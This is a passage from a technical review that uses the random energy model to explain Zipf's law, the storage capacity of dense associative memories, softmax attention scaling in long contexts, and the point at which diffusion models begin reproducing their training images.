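Suppose someone repeatedly tosses 100 coins, drawing a new bias uniformly between 0 and 1 before each round and giving all the coins that bias. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A particular sequence with k heads has probability 1/(101 × C), where C is the number of sequences with k heads. Its energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, ln C + ln 101, and the entropy at that number of heads is ln C. Energy and entropy therefore differ only by a constant, which gives Zipf's law to leading order, even though the coins do not interact and no parameter was tuned. The energies range from 4.6 to 71.4. With the bias fixed at 0.3, they would average about 61, with a standard deviation of 3.9.

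In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013), Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta prove a general version of this result, which holds when an unobserved variable influences many observed ones and varies widely enough. In their simulations of 200 non-identical spins, the fitted slope of frequency against rank was −1.012, and −1.011 when they added random interactions between the spins. Zipf's law disappeared when the unobserved variable hardly varied. They also found behaviour close to Zipf's law in recordings from a blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron, and reproduced it with a simple simulated neuron given the same stimulus.

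*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) extends the result to almost any relation between the hidden and observed variables. The extension requires that the entropy of the observations change substantially with the hidden variable and that the resulting energy distribution have no gaps. Word frequencies are one example. There are many nouns, most of them rare, and few words like "the", which are common. Zipf's law appears only when the parts of speech are combined. The final version, *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (2016), also provides methods for checking whether this explanation applies to a given data set.

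*Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) finds that in mean-field models, where every component interacts with every other, fluctuations at the critical point are too small to produce an observable Zipf's law. The paper doesn't rule out Zipf's law among the rarest states. But if a hidden layer clearly follows Zipf's law, a widely varying hidden variable is a more likely cause than this kind of criticality.

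Duranthon and colleagues accept the mechanism and include it in their own account. The features of the data, such as the shape of a digit, act as the hidden variables, and a layer that captures them acquires a broad range of energies. This is a reasonable defence of relevance, because it explains why trained layers should have more of it than untrained ones. It doesn't support the claim that the layers resemble a REM at its transition. In the coin example, changing one toss changes the energy only slightly, so the energies are far from independent, yet the density of states has the same exponential form.

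Aitchison and colleagues calculate how much of the variance of the energy comes from differences between the average energies at each value of a hidden variable. The share is 58% for words grouped by part of speech. For 30 cells in mouse retinas, it is 67% when the hidden variable is the time since the stimulus began, and 95% when it is the number of cells that fire. MNIST images come with labels, so one could do the same for a hidden layer, with the digit or the overall brightness as the hidden variable. If the share were high and the energies for each digit covered only a narrow range, the mixture of digits would explain the broad spectrum without a freezing transition.

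## Adding a signal: memory retrieval and softmax attention

An associative memory differs from the basic random energy model in having one special configuration, the stored pattern that the user wants to retrieve. Retrieval depends on whether that pattern's signal term is larger than the sum of the random terms from the other patterns. The same competition between training images determines when a diffusion model reproduces its training data.

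### A memory whose update step is attention

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a network of N binary neurons that stores patterns as low-energy states. Starting from a damaged copy of a pattern, the network flips neurons one at a time, lowering the energy with each flip, and usually ends close to the original. It can hold only about 0.14N random patterns.

Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, explain such limits when the energy is minus the sum of (x·ξ)^k over the stored patterns ξ. Hopfield's network has k = 2. When the state x equals a stored pattern, that pattern pushes each neuron towards its stored value with strength about N^(k−1). The other P patterns push at random, and their total has a standard deviation proportional to √(P N^(k−1)). The two are comparable when P is of order N^(k−1), so the network can store more patterns when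 k is larger. Researchers call networks with these steeper energies dense associative memories.

If an exponential replaces the power, the number of patterns can reach exp(αN), where α is the load. A few unusually similar patterns can then dominate the noise, so the variance is no longer a useful measure of it. Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, point out that with an exponential, unlike with a power, the capacity also depends on how the patterns are distributed.

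Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, solved a version with continuous values, in which the energy of a state x is

E(x) = |x|²/2 − (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λ x·ξ_μ).

The sum runs over all exp(αN) patterns, and λ is the sharpness. The gradient of this energy is x minus a weighted average of the patterns, so a gradient step of size 1 replaces x with that average:

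x_new = Σ a_μ ξ_μ, where a_μ = exp(λ x·ξ_μ)/Σ exp(λ x·ξ_ν).

This is softmax attention with a single query, x. An attention layer averages a list of values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Here the patterns are both the keys and the values.

### The load at which a typical pattern is lost

Suppose every component of every pattern is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. Lucibello and Mézard set the state equal to one pattern, ξ₁, and separate that pattern's term from the rest of the sum in the energy. The term for ξ₁ is the signal, and it equals exp(λ|ξ₁|²), which is about exp(λN).

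The noise is the sum of exp(λ ξ₁·ξ_μ) over the other patterns. Given ξ₁, these dot products are independent Gaussian numbers with variance N. The noise is therefore the partition function of a REM with exp(αN) energies at inverse temperature λ, and it freezes at λ = √(2α). Written as exp(λNφ), it has

φ = α/λ + λ/2 for λ up to √(2α), and φ = √(2α) beyond.

The signal dominates when φ is below 1. Solving φ = 1 for α gives the largest load at which the network retrieves a typical pattern:

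α₁ = λ(1 − λ/2) for λ up to 1, and α₁ = 1/2 for larger λ.

At λ = 0.8, the threshold load is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With N = 100, the signal is e^80. At a load of 0.40, the noise is about e^72 and the wanted pattern has a softmax weight of 0.9997. The signal and noise are equal at a load of 0.48. At 0.50, the noise is e^82 and the wanted pattern's weight drops to 0.12. Past the threshold, the weights become nearly uniform and the state moves towards the average of all the patterns, which is close to the origin.

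Raising the sharpness λ above 1 does not increase the capacity. The noise is then frozen at the threshold, so its exponent grows in proportion to λ, as the signal's does. An annealed calculation would miss this freezing and use α/λ + λ/2 at every sharpness. It would predict that the capacity falls beyond λ = 1 and reaches zero at λ = 2, where the correct value is still 1/2.

The derivation assumes that the state is independent of the other patterns. That is true at ξ₁ itself, and Lucibello and Mézard argue by continuity that a ball of starting points around ξ₁ also leads back to it. The state returns close to ξ₁ but not exactly to it, because the gradient at a stored pattern is only approximately zero at finite sharpness, as Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*. In the retrieval phase, the error shrinks exponentially with N.

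### Retrieving every pattern is much harder

Below the threshold, a randomly chosen pattern is almost certainly retrievable. But with exponentially many patterns, some can fail even if failure is exponentially unlikely for any one of them. Short patterns have the weakest signal, because the signal depends on a pattern's squared length.

In the limit of large λ, pattern ξ fails if some other pattern η has a larger dot product with it than ξ has with itself. Given ξ, the dot product ξ·η is Gaussian with variance |ξ|², so it exceeds |ξ|² with probability roughly exp(−|ξ|²/2). Averaging over the Gaussian components of ξ gives 2^(−N/2). With P patterns there are about P² ordered pairs, so no pattern should fail as long as P is below 2^(N/4), which corresponds to a load of (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173. The patterns that contribute most to the average have half the usual squared length.

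Lucibello and Mézard obtain the same value as a lower bound on the load at which all patterns are retrievable, and find that it applies for λ above about 0.70. For N = 100, requiring a typical pattern to be retrievable allows about 5 × 10^21 patterns, while requiring all of them to be retrievable allows only 34 million. In their simulations at large λ, the all-pattern threshold was close to the bound and far from 1/2. It is still not known whether the bound is exact.

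If the patterns lie on a sphere, all with squared length N, none is unusually short, so the two thresholds coincide. The load has no upper limit, because two different patterns of equal length always have an overlap below 1. The capacity grows as about (1/2) ln λ for large λ.

### How far away the query can start

A memory is useful only if it works from a partial or noisy query. If the query is a random starting point with squared length N at an angle θ from the wanted pattern, the signal's exponent becomes λN cos θ and the noise is unchanged, so the network retrieves the pattern in one step if cos θ is above φ. Lucibello and Mézard conjecture that starting points at larger angles fail even with more steps.

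| Load α | Largest angle, Gaussian patterns | Largest angle, patterns on a sphere | Sphere: λ at which retrieval begins | Sphere: λ beyond which the angle stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63° | 65° | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 39° | 48° | 0.36 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 37° | 0.71 | 2.16 |
| 1 | none | 22° | 2.46 | 6.87 |

The largest starting angle from which the network can retrieve a pattern is the angle to the nearest other pattern, and the network reaches this limit only if λ is high enough to freeze the noise. A 65° basin of attraction is large, since unrelated vectors in high dimensions are almost 90° apart. The basin is even larger at small loads. With 1,000 patterns in 1,000 dimensions, cos θ only has to exceed √(2(ln 1,000)/1,000) = 0.12, an angle of 83°. These angles apply to random starting points. An adversary who knew the other patterns could choose a starting point much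 closer to the target from which retrieval fails.

Simulations are difficult because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the dimension N. At α = 0.3, a memory with only 50 dimensions has 3.3 million patterns. Lucibello and Mézard ran gradient descent on small systems and extrapolated to infinite N with a quadratic curve in 1/N. For patterns on a sphere, the result agreed reasonably well with the theory, but they say the validation "cannot be made entirely satisfactory".

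The transition was much smoother for Gaussian patterns because their lengths vary. At λ = 0.8, N = 100 and a load of α = 0.4, well below the threshold of 0.48, the network should still fail to retrieve any pattern whose squared length is below 83. About 11% of patterns are that short.

### Learning from sets labelled by their largest element

The same competition can prevent a model from learning. In multiple-instance learning, each training example is a set of vectors with one label, and a single vector may determine that label. For example, the diagnosis for a tissue slide may depend on one small patch. Levien and GrandPre study sets of exp(αN) Gaussian vectors in which the label is the largest value of w·x, where w is an unknown vector of length R√N. In a fraction q of the sets, they replace one vector with w. This planted vector has the largest value of w·x if R is above √(2α).

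The learner uses gradient descent to adjust a direction b of length √N, a scale ρ and a sharpness λ. Its prediction is the average of ρ b·x over the set, with softmax weights proportional to exp(λ b·x). If u is the overlap between the directions of b and w, the planted vector contributes exp(λuRN) to the softmax sum, and the other vectors contribute the same REM noise as before. The planted vector gets nearly all the weight if uR exceeds φ, and almost none otherwise.

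Freezing and retrieval are separate conditions, so they give four phases.

| Phase | Prediction/N, planted sets | Prediction/N, other sets | Gradient for direction | Gradient for sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, not frozen | ρuR | ρλ | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| Retrieval, frozen | ρuR | ρ√(2α) | Nonzero | Zero |
| No retrieval, not frozen | ρλ | ρλ | Zero | Nonzero |
| No retrieval, frozen | ρ√(2α) | ρ√(2α) | Zero | Zero |

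Without retrieval, the prediction comes entirely from the random vectors, whose scores have the same distribution for every direction b. Turning b slightly towards w therefore changes nothing, and the gradient for the direction vanishes. Once the noise has frozen, the largest score determines its contribution to the prediction, and a further increase in sharpness has no effect. (The nonzero gradients also vanish once the predictions are correct.)

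Levien and GrandPre's main example has α = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and R = 1.2. The noise freezes at λ = √0.1 ≈ 0.316, so it is not frozen at the start, and φ = 0.05/0.2 + 0.2/2 = 0.35. The critical overlap is therefore 0.35/1.2 ≈ 0.29. Their runs start from a range of chosen overlaps. A random direction in 150 dimensions would typically have an overlap of about 0.08 in size, and fewer than one in 5,000 would exceed 0.29. In 22 dimensions, about 9% would. At a fixed load, a random start therefore becomes less likely to succeed as the dimension grows.

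With the other settings, q = 0.2 and a starting scale of 1.7, the limiting equations predict that the sharpness first increases in a run that starts below the critical overlap. This lowers the critical overlap from 0.29 to 0.26, so a run that starts between these values can still cross into retrieval. If a run starts below 0.26, the sharpness stops at 0.316 and the direction never moves. The learner then predicts the average label, 0.59N, for every set, although the true labels are about 1.44N for planted sets and 0.38N for the others.

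Retrieval doesn't guarantee that the learner finds w either. In the limit, all labels are correct whenever ρu = R and λ = u√(2α). A direction 45° away from w satisfies both conditions with ρ = 1.7 and λ = 0.22, because a larger scale compensates for the poor alignment. Only effects that vanish in the limit can then improve the direction.

The limiting equations fail at both transitions. In them, the planted vector's weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the critical overlap. In 150 dimensions, however, the weight rises from about 12% to 88% as u increases by 0.11, so the gradient for the direction is not zero just below the transition. Levien and GrandPre's measured gradients match the equations only away from the transitions.

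The loss function affects the path between the phases but not the phases themselves. If the label only indicates whether a set contains the planted vector, and the learner minimises cross-entropy, the labels contain no information about the size of the largest random score. The sharpness then falls in the unfrozen retrieval phase, instead of rising, until the learner again fails to retrieve the planted vector. Levien and GrandPre suggest using a method other than gradient descent early in training.

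### Thermal noise

In the retrieval calculations so far, the state only moves downhill in energy. *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory* (Petrova, Polyachenko and State, 2026) adds random fluctuations at temperature T to a state on a sphere. T is separate from the sharpness λ, which determines the shape of the energy. Fluctuations tend to move the state away from the pattern because there are more states further away. States with overlap m with the pattern have entropy (1/2) ln(1 − m²) per dimension, and minimising the free energy gives m = (√(T² + 4) − T)/2.

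At T = 0.1, the state still has an overlap of 0.95 with the pattern, but the largest load in Petrova and colleagues' formula for high sharpness falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Much of that apparent loss comes from treating overlaps on the sphere as Gaussian. This approximation also imposes a limit of 1/2 at zero temperature, which Lucibello and Mézard's exact treatment of the sphere does not have. With the exact distribution of overlaps, the same comparison gives a threshold of 0.59 at T = 0.1. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may affect their phase boundaries. Their simulations, which used 148 patterns in 50 or 100 dimensions, are too small to settle the matter.

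Petrova and colleagues also analyse the energy proposed by Hoover and colleagues, in which a pattern beyond a fixed distance contributes nothing. At low enough loads, no other pattern is close enough to interfere, and the state cannot escape at any temperature. Petrova and colleagues describe this as perfect retrieval, although the overlap in their example still falls to 0.87 at T = 0.5.

For Gaussian patterns, Ota and Taki find that a typical memory is never the equilibrium state at any exponential load. The minimum at a pattern has energy −|ξ|²/2, so longer patterns have lower energies. At α = 0.1, the longest patterns have a squared length of about 1.77N and an energy of −0.89N, compared with −0.50N for a typical pattern. Retrieval works only because the state stays trapped near the pattern where it started. Heating reassigns attention in jumps rather than smoothly reducing that pattern's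 attention weight.

### Patterns with structure

Even simple departures from Gaussian patterns change the capacity. Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, report the same threshold, λ(1 − λ/2) up to a maximum of 1/2, for binary neurons and patterns, but they also assume Gaussian overlaps. For independent binary components, the average of exp(λ ξ₁·ξ_μ) is exactly (cosh λ)^N, and comparing signal with noise gives a threshold of λ − ln cosh λ. This is 0.51 at λ = 0.8 and approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 as λ increases, the load at which every possible binary pattern would be stored.

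Real patterns also tend to vary in fewer directions than they have components. If Gaussian patterns of typical squared length N lie in a subspace of dimension D, their dot products have variance N²/D instead of N. At high sharpness, the limit for a typical pattern becomes exp(D/2) instead of exp(N/2). A 1,000-dimensional memory whose patterns vary in 100 directions therefore has the capacity of a 100-dimensional one.

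In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) find a similar decline in a network that maps a cue to a different target. They tested it on synthetic data near a low-dimensional surface, on immune receptors paired with the molecules they recognise, and on sentences paired with a user's intent. The capacity remained exponential but fell gradually as the surface's dimension decreased. Formulas derived for random patterns described all three data sets without refitting. The network recalled stored pairs almost perfectly, but its score for cues it had not stored was only 0.58 on the sentences and 0.11 on the receptors, so a large capacity is little evidence that a memory generalises well.

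Some architectures rely on structure to store more memories. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network in which every binary pattern of the hidden neurons is a stable state, so the number of memories is exponential in the number of hidden neurons. Because the memories share components, they are strongly correlated, and the REM calculation for independent patterns does not apply.

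### How much of this describes a trained transformer

Transformers usually divide the dot product by √N. In Lucibello and Mézard's memory, this corresponds to a sharpness of λ = 1/√N, and the number of retrievable patterns then grows as exp(√N) instead of exponentially in N. For N = 128, the signal is exp(11.3) and the noise from P random keys is about P exp(0.5), so the wanted key outweighs up to about 50,000 others combined. With that many keys, the noise would freeze only at λ = 0.41, well above the actual value of 0.09. With random keys and this scaling, attention therefore fails because it spreads over too many keys, not because the noise freezes.

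In a trained model, the wanted key need not match the query so closely. Suppose the scores of the other M keys are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, the wanted key has score s, and the model multiplies every score by β. The wanted key dominates if βs exceeds ln M + β²/2, provided the noise is not frozen. With s = 5 and β = 1, this holds only for up to about 90 other keys. Increasing β can raise the limit to exp(s²/2), or about 270,000 keys. The smallest sufficient β is s − √(s² − 2 ln M), which is 1.7 for 1,000 keys and 3.6 for 100,000. A model that works on long contexts should therefore have sharper attention on them.

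Experiments with trained models support this conclusion. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls the problem "attention fading" and increases the sharpness with context length. Models trained this way found key information fairly accurately in contexts up to ten times as long as those in training.

How fast the sharpness should increase depends on the assumptions. Scalable-Softmax and the Qwen language models multiply the scores by a factor proportional to ln M, and YaRN uses (ln M)², according to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues derive ln M from a model in which each token has a score of 1 with itself and a fixed lower score ρ with every other token, so β has to exceed (ln M)/(1 − ρ). An earlier analysis based on the REM gave √(ln M). They attribute the difference to the REM's assumption that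 the similarity between tokens is random.

The two results also concern different thresholds. The noise freezes at β = √(2 ln M), whether or not there is a wanted key. For a wanted key with a fixed score s, the smallest sufficient β is about (ln M)/s when 2 ln M is much smaller than s². The logarithmic rule is therefore compatible with random Gaussian scores.

A third answer applies when the dimension stays fixed and the task is only to find the query's nearest key. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for M keys spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the critical sharpness grows as M^(2/(d−1)). In 11 dimensions, a thousand times as many keys would require about four times the sharpness. Distances cannot be negative, so this is the case of energies with a lower bound, and the critical sharpness depends only on how many keys lie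 very close to the query.

Another difference is that a trained model learns its queries and keys instead of drawing them at random. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds that a softmax attention layer learning to copy a token jumps from uniform averaging to copying, whereas a linear attention layer changes continuously. This jump resembles the abrupt retrieval transition, but it occurs in what the layer learns, not in how it responds to a longer list of keys.

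One could test whether the Gaussian calculation applies to a particular attention head by recording its scores on long inputs, removing the wanted key, and comparing the remaining softmax sum with M exp(β²σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores around a mean of zero. A heavier tail than a Gaussian's would make the sum larger. Near-copies of the wanted key would be a more serious problem, because a single key with almost the same score can take about half the weight even when there are few other keys.

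## Predicting when a diffusion model reproduces its training data

A diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss would generate only copies of its training images. For such a model, a REM predicts how much noise remains in a partly generated image when copying begins. Networks in practice don't reach that loss, so the prediction doesn't describe their actual behavior, only the copying they must avoid.

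From here on, n is the number of training images and d is the number of values in each image, so ln n replaces the n ln 2 of the basic model.

### The exact score of a finite training set

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, use a noising process that turns a clean image a into

x = e^(−t) a + √Δ_t z, with Δ_t = 1 − e^(−2t),

where z is Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every value. At t = 1 the image keeps 37% of its contrast, and by t = 5 practically nothing but noise remains. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. At each step it needs the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and points towards more probable ones. A network can learn the score by learning to predict the noise in noisy training images.

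With n training images, the density of noisy images is an average of n Gaussians, each centred on one shrunken image e^(−t) a_i. Differentiating the logarithm of this density gives

score = (e^(−t) Σ w_i a_i − x)/Δ_t, where w_i = exp(−E_i)/Σ exp(−E_j) and E_i = |x − e^(−t) a_i|²/(2Δ_t).

As before, w_i is the Boltzmann probability that x started out as image i, but the noise level is now part of the energy, so β = 1. The score pulls x towards a weighted average of the training images. If the images are independent draws from some distribution, their energies for a given x are also independent, except for the energy of the image that x came from. This independence follows from how the data were sampled, whereas in most uses of the REM it is only an approximation.

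The weights are very unequal in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, and the energy of the source image is typically d/2 = 1,536. Another image whose squared distance from x is 1% greater has a weight nearly 5 million times smaller. As t approaches 0, one weight approaches 1, so generation with the exact score always ends at a training image.

### The collapse time

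Biroli and colleagues find when this happens by comparing the volume filled by noisy versions of the training images with the volume filled by noisy versions of all possible images. The noisy versions of one training image lie close to a sphere of radius √(dΔ_t) around the shrunken image. The logarithm of the volume they fill is the entropy of the noise, (d/2)(1 + ln(2πΔ_t)). If the regions around the n training images don't overlap, their total volume is n times as large. The logarithm of the volume for all possible images is the entropy of the true noisy distribution, S(t).

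At high noise, n separate regions would not fit into the true volume, so they overlap heavily, and a noisy image could have come from many training images. At low noise, the regions fill only a tiny part of it, and a noisy training image identifies its source. The collapse time t_C is where the two volumes are equal:

S(t_C) = ln n + (d/2)(1 + ln(2πΔ_t)), with Δ_t taken at t_C.

For Gaussian data with variance σ² in each of the d values, the noisy values have variance σ²e^(−2t) + Δ_t. The condition becomes ln n = (d/2) ln(1 + σ²/(e^(2t) − 1)), and solving for t gives

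t_C = ½ ln(1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

Biroli and colleagues obtain the same formula by solving the REM formed by the other n − 1 images. Its sum freezes at t_C, which is also when the source image's term overtakes it. In an associative memory, these two events can occur at different loads. They coincide here because the weights are true probabilities, which makes the energy of the source image equal to the energy that dominates the unfrozen sum. Once no other image has an energy that low, the source wins. (The final formula in their appendix has the two time ranges the wrong way round.)

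With n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and σ = 1, n^(2/d) is 1.0071, so t_C = ½ ln(142.5) ≈ 2.5. The table shows how many images would be needed to delay the collapse.

| Training images | Collapse time | Noise relative to signal at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.48 | 11.9 |
| 2.5 billion | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 10^306 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10^1139 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

At t = 2.48, the noise is 12 times as strong as the image, so the noisy image would look like static to a person. But an exact score would already be pulling it towards one particular training image.

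The number of images has to be exponential in d because the information from separate values adds up. When noise and signal are equally strong, each value provides ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats about the source, so 3,072 values provide 1,065 nats. Identifying one of n images takes only ln n nats, which is 10.8 for 50,000 images. The source would stay ambiguous at this noise level only if the training set had more than e^1065 ≈ 10^462 images.

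### Tests on image data sets

To test the criterion, Biroli and colleagues trained networks with 25.7 million parameters on small sets of photographs. Two sets contained 2,000 pictures of lesser pandas and seashores from ImageNet, at different resolutions, and the third contained 200 pictures of churches and conference rooms from the LSUN collection.

Two experiments measured the collapse. The first stopped generation at time t, duplicated the noisy image, and continued both copies with separate random noise. Below the collapse time, both copies should end at the same training image. The second tracked which training image was nearest during generation and recorded when it last changed. The two methods agreed well. At the average time of the last change, the duplicates ended at the same training image in about 60% of cases for all three data sets.

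The prediction requires S(t), which can't be computed directly because the true distribution of panda photographs is unknown. Biroli and colleagues instead estimated the entropy of the noisy training set by adding noise to random training images and averaging the negative log-density. This entropy agrees with S(t) above the collapse time. Below that time, the noisy training set consists of n separate Gaussians, so the two sides of the criterion remain equal. The predicted t_C is therefore the largest time at which they are equal, and it closely matched the measured times without any fitted parameters.

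The data sets were deliberately small, because with more images the network could not have represented the exact score at low noise. The same architecture generated new pictures when it was trained on 40,000 LSUN images instead of 200. The experiments therefore show when the collapse occurs in a network that memorises, but they can't be used to predict whether a given network will memorise.

The same paper describes an earlier transition, speciation, at which the class of the generated sample is determined, such as pandas rather than seashores. Speciation occurs at a time of about ½ ln Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This time doesn't depend on n, and it is 1.25 for the higher-resolution ImageNet pictures.

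### Data that vary in few directions

Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Noise in a direction where all the training images have the same value adds the same amount to every energy, so it cancels from the weights. If the data vary equally in only D directions, D replaces d in the formula for t_C, and σ² becomes the variance in each of those directions. The table keeps the total variance at 3,072, so all three kinds of data have the same overall contrast.

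| Directions | Variance in each | Collapse time with 50,000 images | Images needed for a collapse time of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 2.48 | 10^1139 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 2.43 | 10^107 |
| 10 | 307 | 1.86 | 5 × 10^15 |

Low dimension greatly reduces the number of images needed to avoid collapse at low noise, because that number is now exponential in D. Even with ten directions, though, a model with the exact score would need 5 quadrillion images. Low dimension hardly changes the collapse time of an ordinary data set, because at high noise the information about the source is about half the ratio of the total variance to the noise variance, regardless of how many directions share the total variance.

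### Pixels that see only part of the image

In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli cite extensive experiments in which the exact score failed to generalise on realistic data. They propose Bayesian information restricted diffusion (BIRD), a model that hides part of the noisy image to make its source harder to guess.

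A BIRD model denoises each pixel using a restricted observation of the noisy image, such as a small patch around that pixel. The model calculates the probability that each training image produced this observation. The pixel's denoised value is the average of the training images' values at the same position, weighted by those probabilities. One training image may have most of the weight at one pixel and another at a distant pixel, so the result can be a mosaic that matches no training image.

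Hunt and colleagues prove that a pixel memorises when

I(observation; clean image) > ln n.

The mutual information I is the average number of nats that the observation reveals about the clean image. If I is smaller than ln n, the entropy of the pixel's probabilities is ln n − I. With n = 50,000 training images and a patch that reveals 6 nats, the pixel effectively averages over e^4.8 ≈ 120 images.

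The proof treats the training images as the configurations of a REM, with energy −ln P(observation | image) and β = 1:

1. For a fixed observation, independently drawn training images have independent energies.
2. The average of Z is n times the average of P(observation | image) over all possible images, which is simply n P(observation). This step works for any data distribution, so nobody has to calculate the full density of states.
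3. The average energy follows in the same way, and together they give an annealed entropy of ln n − K. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of clean images after the observation and the distribution before it.
4. As in the basic model, the annealed entropy is correct while it is positive. If it is negative, the sum has frozen, and the true entropy is zero to leading order.
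5. Averaging K over observations gives the mutual information.

Fano's inequality, a standard result from coding theory, shows only that memorisation requires I ≥ ln n. The REM also shows that memorisation begins at that point. The REM theorem assumes that the energies have a smooth exponential law like the basic model's, and that K varies little between observations. When the observation is a noisy training image, the source image contributes its own term, but the threshold is the same under somewhat stronger assumptions.

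When the model uses the whole noisy image to estimate each pixel, I is S(t) minus the entropy of the noise, and the condition becomes the volume criterion of Biroli and colleagues. They derived this criterion exactly for Gaussian clusters and argued that it holds more generally, which the theorem confirms under its assumptions.

The corrections are of relative order ln(ln n)/ln n, which is 0.22 for 50,000 images and 0.15 for a billion, so the transition is gradual in any practical data set. Repeated images also shift the transition. If one image appears k times, its copies together have k times the weight of a single image, and the pixel starts to favour it when I exceeds ln(n/k). With 100 copies among 50,000 images, the threshold for that image falls from 10.8 nats to 6.2.

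Hunt and colleagues tested the entropy formula on 5 × 5 patches, using between 256 and 16,384 training images and a wide range of noise levels. They calculated the entropy directly by summing over the training set. The results closely matched the formula for two artificial data sets whose mutual information they could calculate. For photographs of objects and faces, they compared the entropy with an upper bound, the mutual information of Gaussian data with the same covariance. The measured curves stayed close to this bound, but this is a weaker test than comparison with an exact prediction.

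### The largest safe patch

A larger patch reveals more about the source, so each noise level has a critical patch size above which the pixels memorise. If all the pixels vary independently with variance s² and the noise-to-signal variance ratio of the process is σ_t² = e^(2t) − 1, the critical side length is

L_c = √(2 ln n / ln(1 + s²/σ_t²)).

For 50,000 greyscale images with s = 1, the critical size L_c is 2.2 pixels when σ_t = 0.1, 5.6 when σ_t = 1 and 47 when σ_t = 10. Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar, so a patch carries less information than one with independent pixels, and the critical size is larger than these values.

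The best patch is close to the critical size, because a smaller one discards useful information. In one example at σ_t = 1, a patch 7 pixels wide worked best on a new image. A width of 5 worked poorly on both the new image and a training image, while widths of 15 or more restored the training image almost perfectly but failed on the new one. A good BIRD model therefore starts with large patches and shrinks them as the noise falls, staying close to memorisation throughout.

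### The match to trained networks

Hunt and colleagues compared BIRD models with two types of neural network, U-Nets and diffusion transformers, each trained on 10,000 images. They gave the networks and the BIRD models the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Data set | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
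|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| MNIST | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

Agreement peaked at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the data) and then slowly declined. Networks trained on separate halves of the data also generated nearly the same images from the same noise, so they had not memorised their own training images.

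This is stronger evidence than a fit, because Hunt and colleagues chose the patch sizes by how well the BIRD model denoised held-out images, not by how well it matched the networks. However, they did take the networks into account when choosing the type of BIRD model. For CIFAR-10, they used a version that can take patches from anywhere in a training image, because it agreed better with the networks early in training.

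Pixelwise r² also understates how much the networks change later in training. Early images look like mosaics of patches. After longer training, the images have a coherent overall structure and still hardly depend on which half of the data the network was trained on. The BIRD model does not explain this later stage. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out learning dynamics and any architectural biases other than restricted information.

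### Scale-invariant images

Besides avoiding memorisation, the patches must be large enough to remove the noise. In natural images, the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as k^(−α), with α = 2 − ε and ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3. (The paper's introduction gives the exponent as −2 − ε, but its derivation uses −(2 − ε).) Noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it hides the fine detail first. A good denoiser therefore needs patches at least as wide as the length at which signal and noise have equal power, which grows as σ_t^(2/α).

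At high noise, each pixel provides about s²/(2σ_t²) nats, so a patch of L² pixels provides ln n nats when L is about σ_t√(2 ln n)/s. The largest safe patch therefore grows in proportion to σ_t. If images are exactly scale-invariant (ε = 0), the patch that the denoiser needs grows at the same rate, so a fixed number of training images is enough for images of any size.

For ε above 0, the necessary patch grows slightly faster, and ln n has to increase in proportion to the image width raised to the power ε. If 50,000 images are just enough at a width of 32 pixels, then at 1,024 pixels the model would need about 4 million images for ε = 0.1 and about 20 trillion for ε = 0.3. The exact score requires far more images than either, because its ln n grows with the number of pixels, which is 1,024 times as large at the greater width.

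These figures are minimum requirements for the BIRD model, based only on the correlations between pairs of pixels. Hunt and colleagues note that patches chosen this way work badly on MNIST. Still, in their measurements on faces, objects and digits, the safe and necessary patch sizes grew at similar rates.

### Trained networks do not learn the exact score

The main objection to using the collapse time to predict how real models behave is that it assumes the exact score. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Bertrand and colleagues, which concluded that a network generalises precisely when it fails to fit the exact solution.

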